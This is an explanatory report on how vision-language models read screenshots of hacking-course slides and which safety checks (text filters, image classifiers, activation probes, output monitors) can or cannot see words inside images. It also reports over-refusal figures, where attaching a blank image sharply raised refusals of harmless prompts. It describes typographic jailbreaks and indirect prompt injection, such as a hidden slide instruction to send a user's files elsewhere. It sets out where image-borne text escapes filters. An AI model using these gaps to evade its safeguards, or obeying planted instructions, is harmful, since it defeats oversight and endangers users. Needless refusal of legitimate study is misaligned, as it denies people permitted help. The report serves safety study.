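# Screenshots of offensive-security course slides: how AI models read them, and whether image inputs get past text-based safety filters

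## What happens when someone shows an AI model a slide from a hacking course?

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that accepts images as well as text and answers in text. The main commercial chat assistants work this way, and people use them to summarise and explain screenshots of documents, charts and lecture slides. Some users study offensive security, the practice of testing computer systems by attacking them with the owner's permission. Their slides describe hacking techniques, and AI developers train their models to refuse some requests about hacking. Many of the safeguards began as checks on typed words, which raises the question of whether a model is more likely to answer a request it would refuse in typed form if the request arrives as a picture.

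In a harmless case, a student uploads one slide from a lecture on network scanning and types "summarise this". The slide explains that a computer offers services to a network through numbered ports, and that a scanner sends small probes to those ports and records which ones respond. It names Nmap as a free tool for doing this. The model returns a paragraph that would fit in a networking textbook.

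A student can send the same slide with different requests. Asking the model to explain why some ports don't respond, or to quiz them on the material, is still asking it to teach. But if the student asks it to apply the slide to a hospital's live server, the model would be helping to probe someone else's machine. That could be paid work or the start of a break-in, depending on whether the student has permission, which the slide doesn't show.

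Oaphy, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *COMIC*, build a safety check on this observation. They argue that a check should judge the operation the user wants together with the part of the image it applies to. A system can't tell what "translate this" means until it works out what "this" refers to. They are mostly concerned with innocent-looking text that refers to something harmful in an image, but their reasoning also applies to the student, who sends an alarming-looking image with an innocent request. *EviSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark, asks a model to identify the source of risk in an input. The options include the typed text alone, words in the image, objects in the image, and typed text combined with either. There is also a label for benign inputs that only look sensitive.

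Models respond to the typed request as well as the image, though unevenly. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) tested ten models on images of harmful text. The models refused 10 to 60% of the time when the image came with a harmless typed query, and 61 to 100% of the time when it came with a neutral template query. The lower range is still high for harmless queries. Researchers call refusing a legitimate request "over-refusal".

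### What the courses teach, and why it is dual use

One of the best-known courses is PEN-200, from the training company OffSec. According to OffSec's *PEN 200 Syllabus* (2026), students learn to map target systems with tools such as Nmap and Shodan, look for known weaknesses with the scanners Nessus and OpenVAS, and write reports that tell the client how to repair what they found. The stated aim is both to simulate attacks and to defend against them. OffSec places port scanning under "active information gathering", one of the first stages of a penetration test. The US cybersecurity agency CISA advertises the same course in its public training catalogue, where the *OffSec* entry lists web application attacks among the topics. Universities teach similar material. *Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?* (Tompkins, Wasinger and colleagues, 2026) studied a course that runs from the Linux command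 line through web attacks and cryptography to memory corruption.

Such knowledge is dual use, meaning it is useful to both defenders and attackers. Hack The Box's *IS 567*, another penetration-testing course, notes that both sides widely use Nmap. An administrator can scan the company's network to find a service that someone forgot to switch off, and an intruder can find it with the same scan.

The AI developer Anthropic classes education and certifications as benign in a post on the cybersecurity safeguards of its Claude Fable 5 model. It classes scanning publicly accessible systems as low-risk dual use and penetration testing as high-risk dual use, and says that whether high-risk work is legitimate or harmful depends on who is doing it and under what authorisation. A single lecture can cover all three categories, and the model can infer very little from a screenshot of it about the person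 who took it.

### The basic terms

A model needs to read the words on a slide to answer a question about it. Optical character recognition (OCR) turns the letters in an image into text, and either a separate program or the VLM itself can do this.

Two kinds of safeguard then matter most. Refusal training teaches the model to decline harmful requests. A safety classifier is a separate automated check that flags or blocks the model's inputs or outputs. Some classifiers are text-only filters, which receive typed or extracted text but not the image.

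A jailbreak is an input designed to make a model give help that its safeguards should prevent. A student who pastes in a slide to revise for an exam is therefore not attempting one, even if the slide is full of hacking terms.

Researchers measure jailbreaks by attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests that a model answers harmfully. If a model gives harmful answers to 150 out of 1,000 such requests, its ASR is 15%. To compare images with typing, *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026) defines a modality gap:

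Δ = ASR(image) − ASR(text)

If a model has an ASR of 15% for images and 25% for typed text, the gap is −10 percentage points, so typed text is the more effective attack. The term can also mean any difference in a model's behaviour when it receives the same content as an image and as text.

An ASR depends on how the answers are scored. *Reading Between the Pixels* used GPT-4o as its judge, while *The Uncontrolled Variable* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used a purpose-built classifier. *Text2VLM* (Downer, Craven and colleagues, 2025) counted an answer as unsafe if it was relevant to the harmful request and contained no common refusal phrases. Human reviewers who checked a sample found the refusal label correct 93% of the time. The difference between an ASR of 20% in one paper and 30% in another may therefore reflect the scoring as much as the models.

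### A user's own request is not a prompt injection

Suppose the student writes a question in a text editor and uploads a screenshot of it instead of typing it into the chat. The words in the image are the student's own, and if the question is harmful, the harm falls on someone outside the conversation. The rest of the report focuses on this case.

Now suppose the student uses an AI agent, a model that can open files and send email, to sort a folder of slides from the web. A stranger has hidden a line in one slide telling the model to send the student's files elsewhere. The student didn't ask for this and is the victim of the attack, which security specialists call indirect prompt injection.

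The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) distinguishes jailbreaks from indirect prompt injections by who the attacker is. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the system's main user, while in an indirect prompt injection, the attacker controls an outside document or web page that the model takes in. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* likewise refers to a third party who is neither the user nor the AI. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre gives the example of a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it.

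The remedies differ too. David C argues that language models have no built-in boundary between instructions and data, so designers should limit what a system can do when it handles a stranger's material. Removing an agent's ability to send email protects the student with the folder of slides, but it doesn't stop a user who wants a harmful answer, because that user needs only a text reply.

Writers use the term "prompt injection" inconsistently. The software developer Simon Willison (2024) complained that people were using it to mean jailbreaking, and some still do. Downer and colleagues write of "typographic prompt injection" where the image holds part of the user's own request, and *Reading Between the Pixels* uses the same phrase. This usage has some support, since NIST recognises a "direct" prompt injection in which the user's instructions compete with those of the application's designer.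 Readers can tell what a paper tested by checking who wrote the words in the image, not by the label.

Security staff can run into both problems. Santillana (2026) built a small vision-language model for analysts and notes in *VectraYX-Vision-1B* that a screenshot of malware may itself contain content an attacker planted to mislead the model.

### Three questions in one

Whether a screenshot gets past the safeguards depends on whether the model can read the slide, whether the safety checks receive the slide's words, and whether the model behaves differently than it would with typed text. One of these can be true when another is not.

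Models can misread text even in clean images. Santillana had a small off-the-shelf model, Qwen2-VL-2B, transcribe 50 rendered screenshots of security tools. It recovered 93% of the words at one setting, but only 52% when the images went through the project's own resizing and padding. Downer and colleagues tested four older open models on harmless control questions. The models understood nearly all the questions when they were typed, but noticeably fewer when key words were moved into an image. A model that cannot read a harmful request will not answer it harmfully, so a low attack success rate (ASR) may reflect poor reading rather than effective safety training. For this reason, Downer and colleagues report understanding separately from unsafe answers.

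A model may be able to read a slide even when a separate safety check receives none of the slide's text. OpenAI met this problem when it first gave GPT-4 image input. Its *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), a report on the model's capabilities, safety tests and safeguards, explained that putting written instructions into images makes it infeasible to search for jailbreaks with text-based rules. To test the model, OpenAI converted a collection of known text jailbreaks into screenshots. In the student's case, a text-only filter without OCR would receive only the words "summarise this". A check that does receive the image can still go wrong. Oaphy and colleagues argue that checks which judge the whole input at once are least reliable when the harmful part takes up a small area of an otherwise ordinary page.

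Behaviour is a separate matter again, and Zhang and colleagues isolated it neatly by attaching an image with nothing in it. They sent four commercial models the same typed requests with and without a blank white canvas. On prompts that look toxic but are in fact harmless, refusals rose as follows:

| Model | Refusals, text only | Refusals, with blank image |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12% | 63% |
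| GPT-4o mini | 12% | 46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 11% | 34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16% | 13% |

Only the last model showed no significant change. Three of the four models accepted neutral instructions about as often as before, so the image did not make those models more cautious in general. The blank image had no words on it, so reading cannot explain the shift. For harmful requests, it lowered the attack success rate by 5 to 18 percentage points.

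That result goes against the common belief that an image makes a model more permissive, but it doesn't test that belief, because the requests were still typed. Three open-weight models (models that anyone can download) showed no such increase in refusals of harmless prompts. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusal rate for harmful typed requests fell from 90.7% to 76.9% when one kind of image was attached, while half of the ten models refused more than 90% of such requests whatever the image.

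### How little of the evidence concerns slides

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have given VLMs real slides from an offensive-security course and measured how often they refused or gave harmful help. Most available tests use plain text rendered as an image, or general harmful requests. *Reading Between the Pixels* converted 1,000 adversarial prompts, from an existing collection that spans six categories of harm, into images of text. Downer and colleagues came closer in subject, because two of their four harmful datasets concern cyberattacks and the misuse of tools that run code, but their images were plain numbered lists. On one of those two datasets, the models also refused so few typed requests that switching to images could do little to reduce refusals.

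A real slide has a title, diagrams, sample commands and often the name of the course. These details could make a model more willing to help because they suggest a classroom, or less willing because they fill the image with attack terms. Results from images of plain text cannot show which effect is larger.

Related research doesn't answer this question. Santillana's screenshots come from the right field, but the tests measure how well a model reads them. *LLM-based Multimodal Feedback Produces Equivalent Learning and Better Student Perceptions* (2026) describes a system in which GPT-5 processes lecture slides to give students feedback, but the paper focuses on learning.

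The closest study of actual security students is by Tompkins and colleagues, who followed 309 of them through a semester with an AI tutor built on GPT-4o. Of the students' 142,526 queries, only 3.5% asked for a complete solution, while about a third asked the tutor to check or repair something the student had already tried. This is useful evidence of what such students want from a model, but the tutor worked from typed messages, files and terminal output rather than slides, and the researchers left analysis of its responses to future work. The tutor usually pushed back when a student demanded the full answer, but its instructions told it to teach by asking questions, so its reluctance is not evidence about safety training.

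## How does a model turn a slide into something it can read?

A language model processes typed text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and handles each token as a list of numbers. But a screenshot is a grid of coloured pixels, in which the name "Nmap" is a pattern of dark and light dots. Software has to convert the pixels before the model can summarise the slide or decline to discuss it.

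Developers use three methods to make a slide readable to a model. An application can run a separate OCR program and pass the resulting text to a language model. A VLM can convert the image into tokens directly, as the main chat assistants do with a pasted screenshot. For a PDF, the developer's system can give the model an image of each page along with the page's text.

### A separate OCR program

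OCR is much older than language models. *OCR in the Foundation Model Era* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes machines from the 1950s that compared printed characters with stored templates. Today's toolkits, such as Tesseract and PaddleOCR, work in stages: a detector finds the areas of the image that contain text, a recogniser turns each area into characters, and a last step assembles the results. The output is text with the coordinates of each piece on the page. Once an application puts that text into a prompt, the language model processes it as it would typed text.

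If a slide on port scanning has a diagram, the language model would receive the title, the bullet points and any labels in the diagram. It would not receive the arrow from the scanner to the server, or the box the lecturer drew around one port, unless the toolkit has a component to detect them.

These programs are small and predictable. The PP-OCRv6 toolkit, released in June 2026, has at most 34.5 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), while VLMs built for reading documents often have around a billion. But because the programs work in stages, an error in one stage carries into the next. If the detector misses a line of code, the recogniser never processes it, and the language model has no image to check for it.

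Newer document readers replace some or all of the stages with a VLM that writes out the page, often in Markdown, a plain-text format with simple marks for headings and tables. An application can still pass that output to another language model, which also works from text alone. These readers make different mistakes. When the image is blurred or heavily compressed, they may fill the gap with whatever usually appears in such a place. Li and colleagues cite evaluations that found invented text and phantom table rows as well as omissions. In one case, a bug had left blank pages out of the training data for olmOCR 2, and the model produced text when given an empty page. Its developers fixed the bug and retrained the model, but its benchmark scores stayed the same, which shows that the benchmark had not measured the problem.

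### From pixels to tokens

A general-purpose VLM can process a slide without a transcript, using a vision encoder, a projector and a language model. The encoder cuts the image into small square patches and computes a list of numbers for each one. The projector converts these lists into visual tokens, which have the same form that the language model uses for words. The language model processes these tokens together with the student's typed question and generates an answer one token at a time.

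The model can write out the slide's words if the student asks. If the student only types "summarise this", there may never be a text version of the slide for a text-only filter to check.

The number of patches limits how much detail survives. Early encoders took images of 224 to 384 pixels per side and could miss small characters, according to Li and colleagues. Current models accept far larger images, but many still shrink the biggest ones.

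According to Anthropic's developer guide *Vision*, each patch of an image sent to Claude measures 28 by 28 pixels and counts as one visual token. Claude 4.7 and later models accept up to 2,576 pixels on the longer side and 4,784 tokens per image. For all other Claude models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, the limits are 1,568 pixels and 1,568 tokens.

Suppose the student captures a slide that fills an ordinary 1920 by 1080 monitor. Partly filled patches count as whole ones, so both divisions round up:

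- 1920 ÷ 28 = 68.6, which gives 69 columns
- 1080 ÷ 28 = 38.6, which gives 39 rows
- 69 × 39 = 2,691 visual tokens

The screenshot fits the higher limits, so a newer model processes it at full size, but it is too large for the older models. Shrinking the longer side to 1,568 pixels would give an image of 1568 by 882, which still exceeds the token limit at 56 × 32 = 1,792 tokens. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* gives the correct size as 1456 by 819, which needs 52 × 30 = 1,560 tokens. One more pixel of width would start a 53rd column and exceed the limit.

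The shrunken image is about 76% as wide as the original, so 16-pixel text shrinks to about 12 pixels. In a typical monospaced font, the kind used for code, one patch then spans about four characters instead of three. Most people can still read 12-pixel text, but text that was already small may become illegible.

The older models reduce a 3840 by 2160 screenshot to the same 1456 by 819 pixels, so a sharper capture doesn't help them. The newer models reduce it to 2576 by 1449. Cropping the screenshot to the part that matters helps, because the crop may fit without shrinking. Anthropic suggests cropping for this reason, but warns developers not to cut away context just to enlarge the text.

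### How the developers differ

OpenAI uses patches of 32 by 32 pixels for its recent models. The same screenshot makes 60 × 34 = 2,040 patches, which OpenAI multiplies by 1.2 to bill 2,448 tokens. By default, GPT-6 Astra keeps an image at its original size unless one side exceeds 65,535 pixels, and the system rejects images that need more than 30,000 patches. The 3840 by 2160 capture is within both limits, so it stays at full size and makes 8,160 patches.

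A developer can choose a lower level of detail. At the lowest level, GPT-6 Astra receives an image that fits within 512 by 512 pixels, which would leave 16-pixel lettering about 4 pixels high. The older GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini shrink the screenshot until its shorter side is 768 pixels, which leaves the same lettering about 11 pixels high.

Google instead sets a token budget for each image. According to Google's *Media resolution*, Gemini 3 and Gemini 4 models use about 1,120 tokens per image by default, and developers can choose levels from 280 to 2,240. At the default, each token covers roughly 1,850 pixels of the student's screenshot, compared with 784 for Claude and 1,024 for GPT-6 Astra. Encoders differ in how much information they can fit into a token, so covering more pixels per token doesn't necessarily make Gemini worse at reading the slide.

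| | Anthropic, Claude 4.7 and later | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Google, Gemini 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How image size is counted | Patches of 28 × 28 px | Patches of 32 × 32 px | Token budget per image |
| Default limit | 4,784 tokens and 2,576 px | 30,000 patches and 65,535 px | About 1,120 tokens |
| Cost of a 1920 × 1080 screenshot | 2,691 tokens | 2,448 tokens | About 1,120 tokens |

Because of these differences, two models, or two versions of one model, can receive the same file at different levels of detail. A test report that lists only the model's name and the original image size leaves out part of what determined whether the model could read the image.

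Neither Claude nor OpenAI's models receive an image's metadata, and OpenAI says its models don't process the original file name. Naming the screenshot "lecture-4-scanning.png" therefore wouldn't tell the model that it came from a course. The model has to infer that from the slide or from what the student types.

### PDFs and presentation files

Students often have the whole lecture as a PDF, and for PDFs all three developers combine the other two approaches. Anthropic's *PDF support* explains that the system converts each page into an image, extracts the page's text and gives both to the model. The text typically takes 1,500 to 3,000 tokens per page, in addition to the image tokens. OpenAI's *File inputs* describes the same combination for models that accept images, and OpenAI says ChatGPT Enterprise processes the images in a PDF alongside its digitally extracted text.

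Google's *Document understanding* specifies that, for Gemini 3, the extracted text is the text natively embedded in the PDF. A PDF usually stores a slide's typed bullet points as characters, but it stores a pasted screenshot of a terminal as a picture. The extracted text would then include the bullet points but not the commands in the screenshot, which the model could read only from the page image. A scanned handout may have no embedded text at all.

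Each copy can also supply what the other lacks. Small print that is blurred in the page image may be clear in the extracted text, while a diagram appears only in the image. This may be why Google finds that raising image quality beyond 560 tokens per page rarely improves OCR on standard documents.

OpenAI's API extracts only the text from a PowerPoint (.pptx) file and drops pictures and charts, so OpenAI recommends converting the file to PDF first. Google likewise treats files other than PDFs as plain text, which removes their charts and diagrams. A student who uploads the original PowerPoint file could therefore get a summary that leaves out every terminal screenshot, while a PDF of the same slides would include them.

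Even when a slide is in a PDF, the application's settings can determine whether the model receives the page images or only the extracted text. A May 2026 version of Anthropic's *PDF support* describes two modes on Amazon's Bedrock cloud service. The text-only mode uses about 1,000 tokens for a three-page PDF, while the mode that includes page images uses about 7,000. In one of Bedrock's interfaces, the text-only mode was the default unless the developer turned on citations.

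### What makes slides hard to read

Slides have large titles, which models read easily. The difficulty lies in what instructors put underneath.

Code is often the smallest text on the slide, and code in a terminal screenshot shrinks twice. If the original lettering was 16 pixels high and the lecturer scaled the screenshot to half its width, the lettering is 8 pixels high on the slide. An older Claude model would then shrink it to about 6 pixels. Image preparation can matter a lot: the small model in Santillana's tests transcribed far less of the security screenshots after resizing and padding. OpenAI advises enlarging small text, and Anthropic warns that heavy JPEG compression can make text hard to read. Screenshots forwarded through several apps may have been compressed more than once.

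Commands also give a model less context to work from, and a single wrong character can change what a command does. A reader can guess a smudged word in an English sentence from its neighbours, but a file path, a network address or a string of hexadecimal digits offers few such clues. Li and colleagues report an experiment on scrambled text, where normal language patterns are no use. The MonkeyOCRv2 system recognised 55.4% of it at first, and 72.1% after its developers also trained the encoder to reconstruct the pixels of a page. Security commands are not scrambled text, but a model that relies on familiar phrasing is likely to struggle with both.

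Models can also lose indentation, which in Python determines which lines belong to a loop or a condition. In *Reading, Not Thinking*, Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had models extract the text from images of Python tasks and then solve the tasks from that text. Several models scored zero, and the researchers suggest that the extraction had removed indentation, alignment and other spacing. The benchmark has only 164 tasks, so its scores vary a good deal, but chance is unlikely to explain zeros from several models. Models that work directly from the image at least have access to the spacing.

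To read a diagram, a model must recognise the text and also work out how the parts connect. It can transcribe every label in a network diagram and still get wrong which machine connects to which. OpenAI warns that its models may misunderstand graphs in which solid and dashed lines have different meanings. In *PPTBench*, Wang, Chi and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rebuild 500 scientific flow diagrams as editable PowerPoint slides. The best of 36 configurations scored 77.34, and the median was 24.38. The models had to write code to draw each diagram as well as interpret it, so a low score doesn't prove that a model misread the original.

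### Reading the words but answering worse

A model can also read a question correctly and still answer it less well than if someone had typed it. Sun and colleagues studied this difference in accuracy with six open models and GPT-5.2, using seven benchmarks. They gave the models the material in five ways:

- typed text only
- an image containing everything, including the instruction
- an image of the material with a typed instruction
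- an image, with a request to extract the text and then solve the task in a single answer
- an image from which the model first extracted the text, followed by a new, typed request to solve the task

The table shows the accuracy of GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-VL-8B, a much smaller open model, on six of the benchmarks. The image columns give accuracy on images that contained everything.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.2, text | GPT-5.2, image | Qwen3-VL-8B, text | Qwen3-VL-8B, image |
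|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 92.3% | 90.9% | 78.4% | 71.0% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 81.3% | 80.1% | 43.8% | 35.0% |
| ARC (school science) | 97.7% | 95.5% | 91.7% | 91.0% |
| GSM8K (maths word problems) | 95.8% | 96.5% | 93.6% | 30.7% |
| SQuAD (Wikipedia pages) | 97.5% | 71.7% | 95.0% | 85.5% |
| QASPER (research papers) | 51.9% | 77.3% | 53.3% | 70.8% |

GPT-5.2 lost little or nothing on the first four benchmarks, which showed plain text as black letters on a white canvas, but Qwen3-VL-8B lost more than 60 points on maths. The last two benchmarks used screenshots of Wikipedia pages and pages from research papers. Almost every model did better with images of the research papers than with their typed text. The gaps were often smaller on these real pages than on the synthetic images, though GPT-5.2 fell 26 points on the Wikipedia pages.

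When Sun and colleagues rendered the text of these real pages as plain synthetic images, accuracy was lower than with the original pages. They think this is because models see many real documents in training but few images of text on a blank background. Most of the safety tests described so far used plain images like these, so those tests may understate how well a model would handle a properly designed slide, though Sun and colleagues did not test slides.

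To find out why accuracy fell, the researchers classified 4,195 errors. GPT-5.2 proposed the categories and people reviewed every proposed change. The models skipped their working when given images, and their answers were 5 to 19 times shorter than for text. Qwen3-VL-8B, for example, wrote an average of 618 characters for text and 32 for images. Calculation errors rose from 11.1% to 16.7% of all errors, while the shares of factual and reasoning errors hardly changed. Whether shorter reasoning also leads models to miss reasons to refuse is covered in the section on refusal training.

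A training experiment supports this explanation. The researchers trained Qwen3-VL-8B to reproduce its own worked solutions to typed maths problems when given the same problems as images. Its accuracy on images rose from 30.7% to 92.7%. They trained only the language model, so the unchanged vision encoder must already have been supplying nearly all the information needed.

The rate of misread words was only weakly correlated with accuracy on images (0.238). Sun and colleagues suggest that a few critical words or symbols matter more than the overall error rate. For example, a model can transcribe 99% of a slide correctly and still explain a security command wrongly because it misread one option.

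Adding an OCR step helped some models and harmed others. On the maths problems, the small model InternVL3-8B improved from 42.5% to 87.9% when it extracted the text first and then solved the problem as a separate typed request, while GPT-5.2 fell from 96.5% to 68.2%. Adding OCR in front of a strong VLM could therefore make its answers worse.

Changing the font also shifted accuracy by up to 47 percentage points. Handwriting caused the largest falls, and monospaced fonts did little harm. Most models kept their accuracy when the researchers halved the image's resolution, but did much worse below that. Since terminals use monospaced fonts, a model is more likely to misread a terminal screenshot because the text is too small than because of the font.

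### How well late-2026 models read pages

GPT-5.2 dates from December 2025, and models have improved since. In *ParseBench-2*, Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 44 systems on 4,317 pages, including scans, forms and charts. They designed the scoring to penalize mistakes that change the meaning. A single critical error, such as a wrong number, should lower a page's score by at least ten points out of 100, however long the page is.

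| System | Overall | Text | Tables | Charts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaParse (Agentic Plus) | 90.1 | 90.3 | 94.6 | 92.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 85.7 | 92.7 | 94.1 | 74.1 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (low) | 84.2 | 89.7 | 92.8 | 68.2 |

LlamaParse, a dedicated document reader, came first overall, but its maker, LlamaIndex, also created the benchmark, so its lead deserves some caution. Claude Opus 5.5 was the best general-purpose VLM overall and had the highest text score among the ten leading systems. For slides, the difference between text and chart scores is more informative than the overall ranking. Both VLMs scored about 20 points lower on charts than on text, and some systems described a chart in words without extracting its data.

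The strict scoring matters because output with serious mistakes can still score well on older metrics. For one page, the output of the commercial reader Mistral OCR 4.1 included a table of percentages that was not in the document. That output scored 98.6 on an earlier metric but 58.7 on ParseBench-2. On a hacking slide, an equivalent mistake might be a plausible command that the lecturer never wrote.

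Specialised readers also lead on OmniDocBench, an older benchmark of document pages. Li and colleagues report scores of 93.26 to 96.91 for the specialised and hybrid systems they compare, and 83.76 to 93.70 for general-purpose VLMs on the official leaderboard, so the two ranges overlap slightly.

There is less evidence from actual slides. *Unifying Scientific Communication* (2026) used VLMs to match slides from research talks with passages in the corresponding papers, giving the models images of the slides without a separate OCR transcript. The researchers first confirmed that the models could reliably extract and reproduce the slides' text. A current model can probably read the title and bullet points of a typical hacking slide with few mistakes, but whether it can accurately read a shrunken terminal window or a crowded network diagram on the same slide is much less certain.

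## Which safety checks see the words in an image?

Developers place safety checks before, inside and after the model, and they also review accounts later. Each safeguard uses a different part of the conversation.

A student uploads the network-scanning slide as a screenshot and types "summarise this". The request is harmless, so every check should allow it, but some checks have far more information to judge it by than others.

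### Filters on text

The simplest safeguard is a filter on the typed message, such as a list of suspicious phrases or a small classifier. It doesn't check the image, so it receives the same two typed words whether the image contains a lesson or a harmful request.

The same filter can check the slide's words if the developer first runs an OCR program on the image. The filter then receives "Nmap", "ports" and "probes" along with the typed message.

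In 2023, OpenAI ran images sent to GPT-4V through an OCR tool and calculated moderation scores for the resulting text, in addition to checking the typed prompt. Text-based rules can't search an image for jailbreaks, as the GPT-4V system card acknowledged, but they can search a transcript. Some jailbreaks use visual cues instead of words, and a transcript would miss those.

OpenAI also tested GPT-4V on screenshots of requests from a text refusal dataset. The model and its refusal system together refused 100% of them, which was the company's target. That is a good result for known requests, but it doesn't show how much the OCR step contributed.

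A filter that depends on OCR is affected by OCR errors, so it may miss a line of code that the VLM reads correctly. It may also misclassify text that OCR extracts without error. For example, a transcript of the scanning slide contains many attack terms and nothing to mark them as a lecturer's words, so a crude filter could classify the lesson as a request to attack something.

Some developers use a ready-made moderation service instead of building a filter. OpenAI's service accepts text and images and returns a score for each category of harm. It scores images for violence, self-harm and some sexual content. The category closest to hacking instructions, advice on illegal acts, covers text only.

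If a developer submits the screenshot alone, the service therefore returns 0 in that category, whatever the slide contains. The service hasn't assessed the image for illegal advice, so the zero doesn't show that the slide contains none. The response lists the input types behind each score, so a developer who checks them can tell that the image wasn't assessed. To get a score for the slide's words in that category, the developer would have to extract them and submit them as text.

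### Classifiers that accept images

Other classifiers take the image itself. Meta publishes both kinds in its Llama Guard 3 family, which developers can run alongside a chat model. The 11-billion-parameter version evaluates images together with text, while Meta recommends the 8-billion and 1-billion-parameter versions for text alone. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter classifier that checks text and images against a policy written in plain language. A university could write a policy that allows lessons on port scanning but flags requests to scan a named outside server.

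A classifier that accepts images may still fail to read the words in them. It has its own limits on image size, so it may receive a blurrier slide than the main model does. To reduce this risk, Meta asks developers to give the classifier images in the same resolution and aspect ratio as they give the Llama 3.2 chat models.

Some image checks don't involve reading text. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes one that computes a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of each uploaded image and compares it with the hashes of known child sexual abuse material. A new screenshot of a lecture slide would match none of them, whatever its text. Google Cloud's *Safety classifiers for Claude in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* describes a separate classifier that Google runs on requests to the Claude models it hosts. It also targets child sexual abuse material, not hacking instructions.

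OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* gives a much fuller account of a multimodal safeguard in a working product. According to the card, a language model first checks whether a request for an image breaks the company's policies. If the request passes, a second model, trained to reason about safety, checks all the text and images that go into the image generator, then checks the finished picture before the user receives it. OpenAI can block the request at any of these points.

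This is a change from 2023, when OpenAI described converting the words in an image to text and scoring that text. A monitor that receives the image and the typed request together can also use the layout, the drawings and what the user wants done with them. OpenAI found that its image monitor performed about as well on biological risks as its comparable text-based systems.

But these checks apply to image generation. If the student asks ChatGPT to redraw the scanning slide as a poster, the monitor receives the slide, the request and the finished poster. OpenAI doesn't say the system covers a chat where the student uploads the slide and asks for a written summary. OpenAI has since released a newer version, and its *Deployment safety* page lists a separate system card for ChatGPT Images 2.6.

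### Safeguards inside the model

When a model processes a prompt, each layer of its network computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A probe is a small classifier that uses these activations to estimate whether the conversation is harmful, so it doesn't need a transcript of the slide.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe the probes that they developed at Anthropic. The basic version is a short formula:

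p = σ(w · ψ + b)

Here ψ is the list of activations at one token, w is a list of weights the probe learned in training, and b is a constant. The function σ converts the total into an estimated probability of harm between 0 and 1. During training, the researchers average the totals over consecutive tokens before applying σ, which makes the probe less likely to flag a whole conversation because of one alarming word.

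The model already computes its activations, so a probe adds very little computation. In the final system, the probe screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a second stage, which combines the probe with a separate classifier. The researchers designed and tested this system for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, not for hacking.

OpenAI uses a similar method for cybersecurity. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) introduced "activation classifiers" for two of that family's three models, and OpenAI kept them for GPT-6 Astra. If the activations suggest the model is about to produce something harmful, the system pauses the answer while a separate check examines it, then resumes or stops it. OpenAI trains these classifiers separately for each model because activation patterns differ between models.

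The visual tokens from a screenshot pass through the language model's layers just as word tokens do, so the activations can carry information about the slide. But a probe trained only on typed conversations may miss that information, because the same words may produce different patterns when they arrive as an image. OpenAI doesn't say in its account of these safeguards whether the training examples included images.

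Refusal training also uses everything the model receives, so the model can read the slide together with the typed request and recognise that the student wants a summary rather than help with an attack. Its weakness is that the model may have learned to refuse mainly from typed examples.

OpenAI tried to address this in GPT-4V. It took harmful requests from its text-only training data, replaced the most harmful phrases with pictures of the things they named, and trained the model to refuse the results. In internal tests afterwards, the model refused 97.2% of requests for illicit advice. But the training pictures showed objects rather than written sentences, so this training didn't directly prepare the model for screenshots of text.

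### Checks on the answer

An output check examines what the model writes. The model's summary of the scanning slide is text whether the student typed out the slide's contents, pasted a screenshot or uploaded a PDF, so a text-only filter can check it even if the filter cannot read the words in the image.

OpenAI's monitor for cybersecurity and biological risks works partly on this principle. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a fast classifier first checks whether a conversation touches on either subject. If it does, a slower reasoning model assesses the generated response and blocks it if the risk is high.

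For the earlier GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI reported that the monitor caught 74.9% of cases from prompts, 79.8% from generated answers and 80.6% overall on a deliberately difficult cybersecurity test set. Checking the answers appears to have caught nearly as much as checking both prompts and answers. This is encouraging for screenshots, since the answer is readable even if the request isn't, though OpenAI doesn't say whether the test set contained any images.

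However, an answer can be hard to judge without the question. Suppose the student uploads a quiz slide and asks, "Is the highlighted option right?" If the model replies "Yes", an output check that sees only the reply can't determine what the model confirmed.

For this reason, Anthropic's researchers replaced their separate input and output classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which evaluates the answer together with the request. It assesses the prompt first, then checks the response in batches while the model is still writing. Cunningham and colleagues report that human attackers found about half as many serious vulnerabilities per query as they did with the separate classifiers. But the extra context helps with a screenshot only if the classifier receives the image or a transcript. Otherwise, the only context it has for the quiz answer is the typed question, "Is the highlighted option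 right?"

OpenAI's moderation service can score a model's output, but OpenAI warns that the scores arrive only once the full answer is available. Many applications show an answer word by word, so the scores arrive too late to block text the user has already been shown. OpenAI also cautions that even a refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses harmful content, so an accurate summary of a hacking lecture might do so too.

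### Review after the conversation

Developers also look for misuse across many conversations. This comes too late to stop the first harmful answer, but it can reveal a pattern that no single message would show.

Anthropic monitors potentially harmful cyber use with hierarchical summarisation, which condenses individual interactions into summaries, then analyses the summaries together for signs of a problem with the account. Anthropic has also described using offline classifiers more powerful than its real-time ones to look for jailbreaks. Because such systems examine past interactions, they may be able to identify a screenshot's subject from the model's written answer, even without a copy of the image.

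OpenAI can send accounts that cross certain risk thresholds to deeper automated review and sometimes to a human reviewer. It may then add monitoring, restrict access to some capabilities or ban the account. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model also refuses a wider range of risky cyber requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk. Two students could therefore upload the same slide with the same question and get different answers. OpenAI calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool" and accepts that it may flag some valuable defensive work.

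### The same slide by three routes

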